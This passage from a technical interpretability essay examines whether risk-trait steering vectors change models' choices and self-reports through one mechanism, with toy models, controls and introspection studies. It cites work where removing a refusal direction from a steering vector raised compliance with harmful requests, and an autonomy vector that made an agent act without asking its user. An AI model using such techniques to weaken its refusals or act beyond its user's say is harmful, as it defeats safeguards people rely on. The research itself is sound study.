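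Projecting at every layer also requires choosing a direction for each one, and a rank-one adapter supplies only one direction. When Kocielnik and colleagues built the same steering direction separately at different layers, directions two layers apart typically had an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.5, and directions eight layers apart were hardly more similar than random vectors. They therefore used a separate set of directions for each layer. So projecting a layer-22 write direction out of layer 35 may remove something unrelated to the trait.

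### The extra step in Gemma models

In Gemma models the algebra is less tidy, because of the normalisation between the MLP's output, where Wang and colleagues added their vector, and the residual stream. This step divides the output by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. If the MLP's ordinary output is m and the adapter adds sb, the change that reaches the stream is

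(s/ρ′) g⊙b + (1/ρ′ − 1/ρ) g⊙m

where g is the list of gains, ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate, and ρ and ρ′ are the root mean squares before and after the addition. The direction that reaches the stream is g⊙b, which can differ from b. With it comes some multiple of the block's ordinary output, which varies from token to token.

If all the gains are 1 and m = (1, 7), whose root mean square is 5, the stream in the original model receives (0.2, 1.4). If the adapter adds 6 to the first coordinate of m, the result is (7, 7), which normalises to (1, 1). The second coordinate therefore falls from 1.4 to 1, even though the adapter wrote only along the first. Projecting the first coordinate out of the stream still leaves 1 in the fine-tuned model and 1.4 in the original. The two projected models are therefore equal only if the projection comes before the normalisation.

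Normalisation also flattens dose curves. Doubling the addition from 6 to 12 raises the change in the first coordinate from 0.8 to only about 1.05, and no dose can raise it above about 1.21. An effect that levels off at high doses may therefore reflect this limit rather than anything to do with risk. Researchers can avoid the problem by adding the vector directly to the residual stream, or at least measure it by recording the change that reaches the stream.

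### Scaling the adapter

To scale the adapter, researchers multiply its output by a number c:

h = Wx + cα(a·x)b

Setting c = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and c = 0 gives the original. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the adapter, values above 1 amplify it, and negative values reverse it. If b runs from caution to risk, a negative c should make a model cautious in its choices and self-description. Because a·x can vary between prompts, researchers should record the actual dose, cα(a·x), for each prompt or use a fixed vector instead.

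Negative doses also help separate steering from damage. Suppose an outcome F changes with dose as F(c) = F(0) + sc + dc², where s is the steering effect and d is damage that is the same for positive and negative doses. The damage cancels in the difference F(c) − F(−c), which leaves 2sc. Kocielnik and colleagues call this difference the swing and use it to measure all their effects.

The nearest published scaling experiment is in *Interim Research Report*, which added the vector extracted from its layer-22 adapter to the residual stream at each of 48 layers, using strengths that doubled from 0.001 to 2.048, with both signs. It tested 40 questions, including choices between risky and safe options and questions about the model's own attitude to risk. For each layer, it took the largest effect at any strength below a cut-off of 0.02 or 0.1. The vector affected choices and self-reports at roughly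 the same layers. But taking the largest effect discards how the effect varies with strength. Under a cut-off of 0.1, an outcome that changes fully at 0.01 looks the same as one that changes only at 0.06, so this experiment can't show whether behaviour and self-report respond to the same strengths.

Testing only one or two steering strengths can be misleading, because a vector's effect can reverse as the strength increases. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered five traits of an AI agent based on a Qwen 3.5 model. At strength 2, a vector for autonomy raised the number of actions per scenario that the agent took without asking the user from 0.30 to 2.10, but above strength 5 the agent stopped using tools altogether. A vector for eagerness to use tools seemed to have the opposite effect at strength 2, where the share of scenarios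 with no tool use rose from 38% to 58%. At strength 3, however, the agent made 4.26 tool calls per scenario, compared with 1.34 without steering. Two other vectors, including one for risk, only suppressed the agent's usual behaviour at every strength.

An intervention's effect depends on which tokens it is applied to, as well as on its strength. Yap found that the autonomy vector had no effect when he added it only while the model was writing its answer. On six tasks, Gröger and colleagues found that an adapter kept 83% of its gain when active only on the input tokens, but 12% when active only on the answer tokens. A scaling or ablation experiment that doesn't intervene on the prompt tokens could therefore miss most of the effect.

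### Comparing the two curves

Raw curves of behaviour and self-report against c can't show whether the two move together, even when plotted on the same axes. In the following example, each unit of c adds 2 to the gap between the model's scores for the risky and safe answers, both for the choice and for the self-report. The only difference is that the gap starts at −1 for the choice and −5 for the self-report.

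| Dose c | Gap, choice | Probability of risky choice | Gap, self-report | Probability of "risk-seeking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 0.05 | −7 | 0.00 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.27 | −5 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.95 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.00 | 3 | 0.95 |

The score gaps for the choice and the self-report respond to the dose in the same way, even though the answers flip at different doses, 0.5 for the choice and 2.5 for the self-report. At a dose of 1, the model would gamble but report that it is cautious, which looks like a dissociation if only the answers are measured. This is a good reason to measure the score gap, which has no ceiling, as well as the sampled answer.

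Even score gaps aren't directly comparable, since some questions and some models are easier to move than others. On the card task, the steering effects that Kocielnik and colleagues measured varied 9.8 times as much in their most responsive model as in their least responsive one. When they divided each effect by the standard deviation of the effects of random vectors on the same model and outcome, this ratio fell to 1.9, but the ratio on the risk questionnaire DOSPERT rose from 4.2 to 5.7. The random vectors also have to be applied at the same strength as the steering vector. Between strengths 1 and 8, their effect grew five- to ninefold on the questionnaires and two- to sevenfold on the tasks, so a rise in self-report at high strengths can be mostly noise.

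Comparing doses across tasks also requires a common unit. Kocielnik and colleagues measured the dose relative to how much activations normally vary along the direction, and they recalculated this variation for each task, so the same nominal dose can be a longer vector on one task than on another. Matching the vectors' lengths avoids this, but the same push may then be large relative to the normal variation on one prompt and small on another.

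Different thresholds would still be weak evidence for separate mechanisms, because a shared internal variable can affect two answers that have different starting points. Different saturation points are also weak evidence. In one group of vectors, Kocielnik and colleagues saw the effect on choices rise to 108 standard deviations at strength 3 and fall to 82 at strength 8, because the answers were reaching the largest and smallest numbers the tasks allow.

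Matching curves are weak evidence that the trait and the report share a mechanism. Any smooth response is approximately linear at small enough doses, so two unrelated mechanisms that both depend on the direction b will produce matching lines after rescaling.

A reversal would be harder to reconcile with a single shared variable. If behaviour and self-report both increase with one internal variable, a change of dose that raises one can't lower the other. This would be contradicted if a model's choices became riskier between doses 2 and 3 while its self-reports became more cautious, as long as it still answered coherently at both doses. The variable could still respond differently to the dose under the prompts used for choices and for self-reports, so the finding would need checking with several kinds of question.

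### The controls and what each one catches

An ablation or scaling result can go wrong in several ways, and no single control catches them all.

- Random directions of equal length catch effects that any push of that size would have produced. Kocielnik and colleagues used eight per model and counted an effect only if it lay more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random directions' average. A test against zero would have been too easy to pass, since with twenty test conditions it would have flagged effects of a fraction of a card.
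- Random subspaces of equal rank catch the general cost of removing that many dimensions. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for things like number words and rating formats from the activations, steering no longer moved self-reports, whereas removing twelve random directions left 99% of the effect. This control is weaker than it looks. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, a random direction holds on average 1/4,000 of an activation's squared length, so removing it takes away almost nothing, and a direction that the model actually uses may hold far more.
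- Directions for other traits make up for this, because the model does use them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, started with a model that gave harmful answers 4.48% of the time after training on bad medical advice. Removing its own misalignment direction cut this to 1.30%, but removing one from a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%, although the two directions were almost perpendicular. A direction with no obvious link to the trait can affect self-report as well. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing directions involved in refusing requests made models about 50% better at detecting concepts that researchers had planted in their activations.
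- Coherence checks catch broken models that look cured. A model that produces nonsense gives no harmful answers and claims no bad traits. Li and colleagues had another model rate each answer's coherence from 0 to 100, separately from its harmfulness. Kocielnik and colleagues, who read probabilities and not written answers, recorded how much probability the model gave to any valid answer. At their standard dose this was at least 98% for the questionnaires and the card task but only 4% for the balloon task, where the model rarely replied with a bare number.
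- Unsteered readings under the same ablation catch shifts that the ablation causes by itself. In six of the forty combinations that Kocielnik and colleagues checked, the removal alone moved the answers by more than three units of log-odds (the score gap in the example above). The swing cancels such a shift unless it pushes the answer to the end of its scale, and they found no case of that. For a fine-tuned model, the matching control is the original model with the same direction projected out.

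## Why can both change together without sharing a mechanism?

Suppose an experiment passes all those controls. As the dose rises, the model makes risky choices more often and says "I am risk-seeking" more often, and projecting the direction out removes both effects. Several arrangements inside the model would produce this result, and only some involve a shared mechanism.

An intervention can change an internal state and also make the model report the change by a route that doesn't pass through that state, a general problem that Morris and Plunkett (2025) describe in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. For example, fine-tuning might give a model a taste for risk and, separately, a stored fact, "I am risk-seeking". If the taste for risk then disappeared, the model would still report it.

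### Four causal structures

- One pathway: vector → risk variable → one computation → choice and self-report. The model works out how appealing risk is, and both answers come from the result.
- Two readers: vector → risk variable, then risk variable → computation 1 → choice, and risk variable → computation 2 → self-report. Both computations use the same variable but have nothing else in common.
- Two-part vector: part u → computation 1 → choice, and part w → computation 2 → self-report. The added vector is the sum of u and w, and the model itself needn't connect them.
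- Self-prediction: vector → disposition to gamble → choice, and disposition → describing step → self-report. The model works out what it would choose and then describes that.

If a single pathway produces both the trait and the report, they share a mechanism. With two readers or a two-part vector, they share an upstream cause. In self-prediction, they share a mechanism as far as the disposition, and the self-report then needs an extra step. The stored fact that Morris and Plunkett describe could sit anywhere in a model after ordinary fine-tuning. If all the weights are frozen and training adjusts only one added vector, the fact can only be stored in that vector, as the part w.

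The best evidence that models can predict themselves comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned models to answer questions about their own hypothetical replies, such as whether a reply to a given prompt would favour the short-term or the long-term option. They also trained a second model to predict the first from the same facts. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own replies 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was the stronger model. When further fine-tuning with no questions about the model itself changed its behaviour, its predictions followed the new behaviour.

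Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might predict itself by internally computing its reply and then a property of that reply, but they didn't test this mechanism. Before the models were trained to predict themselves, they did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The risk-trained models had no such training, so it is far from clear that they predict themselves this way.

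Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) similarly propose in *Introspective Coupling* that, during training, the computation that reports a behaviour may come to reuse the one that produces it. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if part of the prompt were missing. The training labels described an earlier version of the model, and although a penalty kept the model's behaviour close to that version, it still drifted a little. Where the old labels and the new behaviour disagreed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on the three tasks. This model, too, was explicitly trained to explain itself.

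The difference between these structures affects whether a self-report counts as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires a relevant causal connection between a model's internal state and the content of its report. Self-prediction would meet this standard, but a two-part vector would not, even if every report it produced were accurate.

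### A toy model

The following linear model is a simplified illustration of a real network. Let h be the activation at the layer where we add the vector. The score gap is u·h for the choice and w·h for the self-report, where u and w have length 1. Adding any vector v changes these gaps by u·v and w·v respectively, whatever h was.

In case A, both outcomes depend on the same direction, which is also the one we add, so u = w = b. In case B, u and w are perpendicular, and we add b = (u + w)/√2, where dividing by √2 gives b length 1.

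If we add b at dose c, both outcomes change by c in case A. In case B, the choice changes by

c(u·b) = c(u·u + u·w)/√2 = c/√2 ≈ 0.71c

and by symmetry so does the self-report. When we divide each curve by its own value at c = 1, all four become the same straight line.

Projecting b out of h makes both outcomes 0 in case A. In case B, the choice becomes (u·h − w·h)/2 and the self-report becomes (w·h − u·h)/2. Adding a multiple of b to h changes u·h and w·h by the same amount, so both differences stay the same. In either case, then, neither outcome responds to the dose after the projection.

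The projected outcomes differ only in that case B leaves something that can vary between prompts. This difference would be hard to use in a real model, where the answers depend on much more than these two directions.

Adding u alone distinguishes the two cases. In case A, u is the same vector as b, so the choice and the self-report both change. In case B, the choice changes by 1 but the self-report doesn't change, because w·u = 0.

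| Intervention | Case A: choice | Case A: self-report | Case B: choice | Case B: self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add b | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Add 2b | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Add 2b, then project b out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add u | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Add w | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The numbers are changes in the score gap. In the projection row, they are changes from the original activation with b projected out.

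The directions u and w can also partly overlap. If the angle between them is θ and b lies halfway between them, adding b changes both the choice and the self-report by cos(θ/2), while adding u changes the choice by 1 and the self-report by cos θ. At 60 degrees, adding b changes both by 0.87, but adding u changes the self-report only half as much as the choice. Scaling b does not reveal this partial overlap.

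In Case A, u = w means only that both outcomes depend on the same direction at this layer, which could happen through one pathway or two separate computations. Splitting the vector can show that it has two parts, but it can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

Measuring angles between vectors can't replace the splitting test either, because perpendicular vectors can act on the same mechanism. In case A, if n is any unit vector perpendicular to b, then (b + n)/√2 and (b − n)/√2 are perpendicular to each other, yet each changes both outcomes by 0.71. Yap found something similar in a real model. The steering vectors for five traits were nearly perpendicular, with a largest cosine of 0.086, but their effects fell mostly along one axis of behaviour, which Yap calls agency.

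### Why one vector can serve several mechanisms

A rank-one adapter can write only along one line, but any number of later computations can respond to what it writes. If k computations each measure the activation along their own direction, and those directions are perpendicular unit vectors, then the sum of the directions divided by √k is a single vector of length 1. Adding it changes each measurement by 1/√k. With 100 computations, each measurement changes by 0.1, and making the vector 10 times longer raises the change to 1. However, the adapter can't control the trait and the report separately. The ratio between what it writes along the trait's direction and along the report's direction is fixed, so it can't write more of the first on gambling questions and more of the second on questions about the model.

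Bozoukov and colleagues describe behavioural self-awareness as "an easily modulated linear feature" because one vector can recover it. But one vector would also recover it in case B, where that vector contains two features.

In the pure form of case B, training on choices alone would never produce such a sum. Suppose the model gives the trained answer with probability p = σ(u·(h + v)), where the logistic function σ turns a score gap into a probability. The loss is −log p, and its gradient with respect to v is −(1 − p)u, so training moves v only along u. But the trained risk vectors did change self-reports, so the pure form of case B can't describe them.

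A small change to the example avoids this problem. Suppose the score gap for the choice is (u + w)·h, while the self-report still depends only on w·h. Here u might make large prizes look attractive, and w might represent a bold character. Every training question now pushes v along u + w, and training finds b = (u + w)/√2. Adding b changes the choice by 1.41 and the self-report by 0.71. Adding w changes both by 1, while adding u changes only the choice.

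Training keeps both parts because both improve the choices, and their sum is still one vector. So the part of a trained risk vector that affects self-reports may account for only some of the vector's effect on choices.

Steering vectors in real models often have several parts. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) built an "unsafe" vector by subtracting a model's average activation on safe responses from its average on unsafe ones. They looked for separate directions within such differences and found some that made the model refuse requests or call them illegal. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of compliance with harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.018 without steering and 0.057 with the unsafe vector at layer 13. Removing a refusal direction from the vector raised the score to 0.352, so the vector had contained parts that worked against each other.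 The effect was much smaller at the other layer they tested in Qwen, and absent at the later of the two layers tested in Llama 3.1 8B. These vectors came from averages, so a vector trained on choices might be less mixed. Kocielnik and colleagues have deliberately built sums of a behaviour vector and a self-report vector in real models.

An older result has almost the same algebra as case B. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied experiments that copy the component of an activation along one direction v from one prompt to another. A successful copy seems to show that v carries the information that differs between the prompts. But v can be the sum of two unrelated perpendicular directions, divided by √2. One differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output. The other can affect the output but is the same on both prompts, so Makelov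 and colleagues call it dormant. If the prompts differ by δ along the direction with no effect, the copy adds

(δ/√2)v = (δ/2)(disconnected direction + dormant direction)

The disconnected part does nothing and the dormant part changes the answer, although neither direction would have worked alone.

Makelov and colleagues also show that this kind of copy is approximately equivalent to a rank-one change to the model's weights. This could explain why rank-one edits can change a model's factual answers even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. By the same reasoning, a rank-one adapter that produces a trait at layer 22 might not use a representation of the trait that the model already had there.

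Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?* that not everyone accepts that the pathway was dormant, and they put more of the blame on the training objective. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying one learned direction of the final activation changed the model's verdict on a movie review three times as much as copying the entire activation.

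That direction had been trained with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the effect grows. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation instead, most of the excess disappeared. *Interim Research Report* also trained its risk vector with cross-entropy on the model's choices. Adding a vector differs from copying one, but here too a strong effect is poor evidence that training has isolated a single variable.

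Outputs can match the training data even when the intended mechanism is missing. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to report the activation of one of its own neurons. The reports were accurate on new text. The researchers then replaced the neuron's value to test whether the reports would change with it. They sometimes did for neurons in early layers, with correlations as high as 0.86. For neurons in late layers, the reports tracked the replaced values no better than chance at every token except the last. The model had been predicting the neuron's value from other signals that usually correlated with it. Adding the replaced values to the training data fixed most of the problem. Tang and colleagues trained the reports directly, while the risk experiments trained only choices, but a loss on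 choices also doesn't specify how the model should produce its answers.

### Levy's objection

*Interim Research Report* suggested there might be no separate "awareness mechanism", partly because its vector affected choices and self-reports at roughly the same layers. The results also hardly changed when the team rewrote its ten questions about the model's attitude to risk without the word "you", which it expected would stop the model from using any such mechanism.

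Josh Levy, commenting in 2025, objected that the vector might carry the tendency and the awareness of it in different amounts. Levy pointed out that the vector had a smaller effect on the questions about awareness, and doubted that removing "you" from a question changed much. "Which is better, safety or risk?" still seems to be about a general tendency, much like "which do you prefer, safety or risk?"

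In the toy model, Levy's proposal resembles b = (2u + w)/√5. Adding this vector changes the choice by 0.89 and the self-report by 0.45. The two curves are again identical after rescaling.

The author who replied accepted that the evidence was inconclusive but warned against reading much into the effect sizes, because the question sets were so different. The author thought it was more principled to compare how each effect varied across layers, as the team had done.

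Even with a single pathway, self-reports would change less than choices if answers to the self-report questions were harder to change. This removes one of Levy's reasons for suspecting two parts, but it isn't evidence against there being two. The comparison across layers doesn't rule out two parts either. If adding a vector at layer 20 has an effect, something at or after layer 20 responds to it. Two separate computations at similar depths would give the same pattern as one. Both could even be in the same MLP, since a single MLP has thousands of hidden units.

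### Telling the structures apart

A test can distinguish a shared mechanism from separate ones only if the two would produce different results. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) gives an example. Steering a model along either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction can make it refuse requests, so refusals alone don't show whether the two directions are distinct. The researchers therefore designed a "reply inversion" task, on which the two directions had opposite effects. For risk, the corresponding test is to look for a vector that changes choices but not self-reports, or the reverse.

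To distinguish one shared pathway from two separate pathways that read the same direction, researchers have to intervene later in the network. They could use activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another, to look for components that only one answer depends on. Some such components must exist whatever the structure, because one answer is a letter and the other is a description. The distinction is therefore partly a matter of how much of the computation happens before the two answers separate.

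Self-prediction has an asymmetry that the other structures lack. Anything that changes the model's disposition to gamble should also change its self-report, but a change to the step where the model describes itself can alter the report without affecting any choice.

The predictions below assume roughly linear responses and doses at which the model still answers coherently.

| Structure | Scaling b | Projecting b out | Splitting the vector | Intervening further downstream |
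|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pathway | Both change, and the rescaled curves match | Neither responds to b | Every part changes both, in the same ratio | Components affect both until the model words its answer |
| Two readers | Same | Same | Every part changes both, in the same ratio | Many components affect only one |
| Two-part vector | Same | Same | u changes only the choice; w changes the self-report, and also the choice if the choice reads w | Components that respond to u affect only the choice |
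| Self-prediction | Same | Same | A part that changes the disposition changes both; another part may change only the self-report | Changing the disposition affects both; changing the describing step affects only the self-report |

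## Is the changed answer a self-description or a shift in vocabulary?

The vector might make words about risk more likely in every context. This would be a simpler explanation for the answer "I am risk-seeking" than the one assumed so far, that the model is describing itself. The model would then answer "risk" to almost any question that offers the word, and its self-ratings could change without any self-knowledge.

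Adding a direction v to a transformer's final activation h could change an answer just by shifting the model's vocabulary. The output matrix holds one vector w_t for each token t, and (leaving out normalisation) the token's score is w_t·h. Adding v to h therefore changes the score by w_t·v, whatever the prompt was. If v adds 1 to the score for "risk" and takes 1 from the score for "safety", the odds of "risk" over "safety" rise by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, whether the question is about the model or about mountaineering.

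A word bias like this could explain the self-reports but not the choices. The letter of the risky option varies between gambling questions, so a push towards the word "risky" favours neither letter. To explain both effects, the vector would need to produce a concept bias, which would make the idea of risk more prominent throughout the model's computation. The model would then pick whatever matched that idea, whether the letter of the riskier option or the word "bold".

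### Reading the vector as words

*Interim Research Report* compared two vectors, the one from its safe copy's layer-22 adapter and the one it had trained directly, with the output vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary. The table gives some of the tokens with the highest and lowest cosines for each vector, along with the values.

| Vector | Most similar tokens | Least similar tokens |
|---|---|---|
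| Extracted from the adapter | 降低 (Chinese for "reduce", 0.100), "cautious" (0.082), "limiting" (0.082), "reduction" (0.076) | "thrilling" (−0.078), "exhilarating" (−0.070), "overflows" (−0.069), "höher" (German for "higher", −0.066) |
| Trained directly | "titleImageUrl" (0.064), 降低 (0.059), "JDBC" (0.056) | "intrigue" (−0.068), "postage" (−0.067), "intoxicating" (−0.065), "zest" (−0.064) |

These cosines are so small that their size alone proves little. Gemma 3 12B has activations of 3,840 numbers and a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. If the output vectors pointed in random directions, a typical cosine would be about 0.016, but the largest of the 262,000 would still be about 0.07. The extracted vector's best matches are mostly just above that. They are convincing because the matching tokens share a meaning across several languages.

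The directly trained vector looks nearly uninterpretable by this measure, with cosines no larger than expected by chance. Vectors trained this way still change both choices and self-reports, so neither effect seems to need a strong direct push towards cautious words.

This doesn't rule out a word bias, because the readout covers only the direct path from the vector to the output. About 25 layers come after layer 22, and any of them could turn an unreadable direction into a push towards "cautious". Researchers can look for this by running the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and the output matrix to the whole activation at each layer, on text unrelated to risk, with and without the vector. If the vector made words about caution more likely there too, it would have a general effect on vocabulary. *Interim Research Report* had a suitable text, the Wikipedia passage on poetry,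 but used it only to extract the vector.

Many of the words in the extracted vector's list are about quantity rather than risk. Its closest matches include "reduced" and the Kannada word for "less", and "overflowing" is at the opposite end. The vector may therefore partly mean "less", which would lower a rating out of 100 whatever the scale measured. Such cues can matter a good deal. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed quantity cues and other surface cues from vectors built from task instructions, only 32% of the effect on choices remained.

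### The questions without "you"

*Interim Research Report* also tested the vector on four sets of ten questions:

- questions about the model's own attitude to risk
- the same questions reworded to sound objective, without the word "you"
- choices between a risky and a safe option, in a different format from the training questions
- multiple-choice questions held out from training.

Removing "you" hardly changed the answers, and in the sweep across layers all four sets responded at roughly the same depths. The effect on the questions about the model may have extended into slightly later layers, but so did the effect on the reworded questions and the choices in a new format, so the team suspected that the training format was responsible. The team inferred that the model doesn't handle self-awareness in a different MLP from choices, and that there may be no separate awareness mechanism.

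The result without "you" supports this inference, but if the model answers "which is better, safety or risk?" the same way as "which do you prefer?", it may not be describing itself in either case, and so would need no separate awareness mechanism. A concept bias would change both answers equally, but so would a real preference for risk that the model uses to answer both questions. The latter is roughly Levy's point that the two questions mean much the same.

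A concept bias would also produce similar layer profiles, which is another reason to treat them as weak evidence for a shared mechanism. With such a bias, answers to any question that mentions risk would begin to change at about the depth where the model uses the concept.

The last few layers could be more informative than the overall profile. A vector added after the final layer can act only through the output matrix, so it can still favour "risk" over "safety" but cannot systematically favour the letter of the riskier option. If the vector produces a word bias, it should therefore affect word answers at later layers than letter answers. Three of the four sets respond slightly late, which would fit a word bias if their answers were words, but it also fits the team's format explanation. Asking the same questions with both kinds of answer would separate the effect of format from that of subject.

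### Detecting a concept and naming it

Researchers who study whether models notice changes to their own activations have had to deal with the same problem. In the basic experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, they tell the model that they may inject a "thought" into its activations. On some trials they add a steering vector for a concept such as bread, and they ask the model whether it detects a thought and what it is about. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes answered both questions correctly.

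Naming the injected concept is weaker evidence of self-description than answering "yes" when asked about detecting an injection. A vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model can name the concept through word bias alone. The "yes" is harder to explain this way, because bread has no obvious connection with having received an injection.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested whether models can detect an injected concept without naming it correctly. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers but named the right concept in only 13.9%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the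 models detect something unusual without identifying it, and that they name the right concept only because the injected vector still makes them more likely to talk about it.

In a test on Qwen, the injection stopped at the end of the user's question. The detection rate stayed almost the same. The model mentioned the concept far less often when the injection was at layers 50 to 90, but stopping early made no significant difference for injections at layers 20 to 40. A continuing push towards the word therefore can't be the whole explanation for naming at those earlier layers.

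Stopping the injection also doesn't remove all traces of it. Attention stores a key and a value for each token the model reads, and those from the injected tokens remain available while it answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only during earlier context, and the model could still identify them to some extent. After it had read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, up from 0.61. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would carry 3.17 bits. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a stored trace can make a word more likely without the model recognising it as an injected thought.

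Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the components responsible for detection and naming in Gemma 3 27B. Detection worked best when they injected the concept in the middle layers, whereas naming kept improving as they moved the injection towards the late layers. To measure naming separately, they started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model fill in the topic. They also found MLP features, which they call gates, that normally push the model towards answering "No". Injecting a concept suppresses these features. Resetting them to their uninjected values reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%, but naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. They conclude that the two abilities depend on largely distinct mechanisms with a weak overlap.

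Other controls weaken even the detection result. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether the researchers had injected a thought into *another* model, about which it had no evidence. At many layers, it said yes as often as when asked about itself. At one of the better settings, where the two rates differed clearly, it still claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of coherent answers and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. The detection rate at such settings was higher than the rate of yes answers to any of these control questions, so a tendency to agree doesn't explain all of it.

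In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B often called this an injection too. When the researchers offered the prompt as a third possible explanation, neither these models nor Qwen2.5 72B could reliably tell it from an injection. The researchers suggest that the models detect anomalies in general rather than changes to their activations specifically.

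### The same control for a trait vector

Reporting a trait is more like naming an injected concept than detecting that one was injected, because a report such as "I am risk-seeking" has specific content. In the concept-injection results, a push towards certain words explains naming better than it explains detection. Success at detection is therefore weak evidence that a trait report is a self-description.

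To apply the stopping control to risk, researchers would add the vector while the model reads a question about itself and remove it before the model answers. For one-word answers, they would also need to leave it off the last token of the prompt, because the model computes its answer there. The directly trained vector in *Interim Research Report* acted only on that token, so the control would remove it entirely. A vector extracted from an adapter would be a better choice, since the adapter acts on every token.

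If the self-report survived, a direct push on the output words couldn't explain it, but a concept bias still could, because the stored keys and values might carry the idea of risk. If the self-report disappeared, the result would fit either a word bias or a real self-description that the model computes at the last token. Running the same control on the choices would help interpret that result. A word bias can't select the right letter, so if the choices disappeared too, that would suggest that the last token matters for every answer.

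Neither result would transfer directly to a permanently adapted model. Its adapter acts on every token, including those in the answer, so the model has no normal state in the same conversation against which the trait would seem unusual. Switching the adapter off halfway makes the original model answer using the adapted model's stored keys and values, which never happens in ordinary use. Lederman and Mahowald limit their conclusion to injections and say that other mechanisms may dominate elsewhere, such as in a model's knowledge of its preferences.

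A vector can also change how readily a model makes claims about itself. Macar and colleagues trained a constant vector, added to the output of one layer's down-projection, using replies that correctly announced or denied an injection. On concepts not in the training data, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points with no false positives. They think the vector mainly made the model more assertive in reporting and did not create a new ability. A risk vector might similarly weaken a model's tendency to deny that it has a personality. *Interim Research Report* had to work around this tendency by asking questions without the usual chat formatting. Asking about an unrelated trait, such as patience, would show whether the vector makes the model more likely to claim traits of any kind.

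### Reports that follow the examples in the prompt

A self-report may also depend more on the surrounding text than on the intervention. In the 2026 workshop paper *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad tested this with steering vectors for joy, anger, fear and calm in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Konrad first recorded how each steered model answered questions about its feelings, then asked the unsteered model to predict its own answers under steering towards, for example, joy. In one condition, the prompt also included four example answers that actually came from steering towards a different emotion, such as anger.

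Konrad measured the pull of the wrong examples by comparing word overlaps:

pull = overlap(prediction, wrong emotion's answer) − overlap(prediction, named emotion's answer)

A positive pull means the prediction shares more words with the wrong emotion's answer. Each figure below averages 240 cases across 12 pairs of emotions and 20 questions.

| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
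|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Four wrong examples | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| Change | +0.055 | +0.066 | +0.126 |
| Pull when the prediction is the named emotion's own answer | −0.957 | −0.751 | −0.900 |

The examples moved all three models' predictions slightly towards the wrong emotion, by about 14% of the size of the last row for Llama, 9% for Gemma and 6% for Qwen. Without examples, the predictions were barely closer to the right answer than to the wrong one, so there was little accurate self-prediction for the examples to disturb. In a case that *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* presents as typical of Llama, the prediction shared no content words with the joy answer and only a few with the anger answer.

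The prompt in this condition introduced the wrong examples only as previous answers, with no label, and then asked for a prediction under joy steering, so a model could reasonably imitate them. In a second version of the test, the model had to state which emotion the examples came from. When it stated a different emotion, the pull was close to zero in all three models. When it stated the named emotion, the pull was clearly positive in Gemma and Llama but not in Qwen.

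The model making the prediction was also unsteered. It was given only the name of an intervention and had no altered state to inspect, so the experiment doesn't show what a model carrying a risk vector would do. But the design would work well for risk. Researchers could keep the vector on while the prompt shows another model's cautious answers, labelled as that model's, and check whether the steered model still rates itself as risk-seeking.

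### Questions that separate the explanations

Different biases predict different answers once the format of the question changes. The table gives simplified predictions for a vector that pushes towards risk.

| Question | Word bias | Bias towards large quantities | Tendency to agree | Concept bias | Self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you prefer risk or safety?" | "risk" | No change | No change | "risk" | "risk" |
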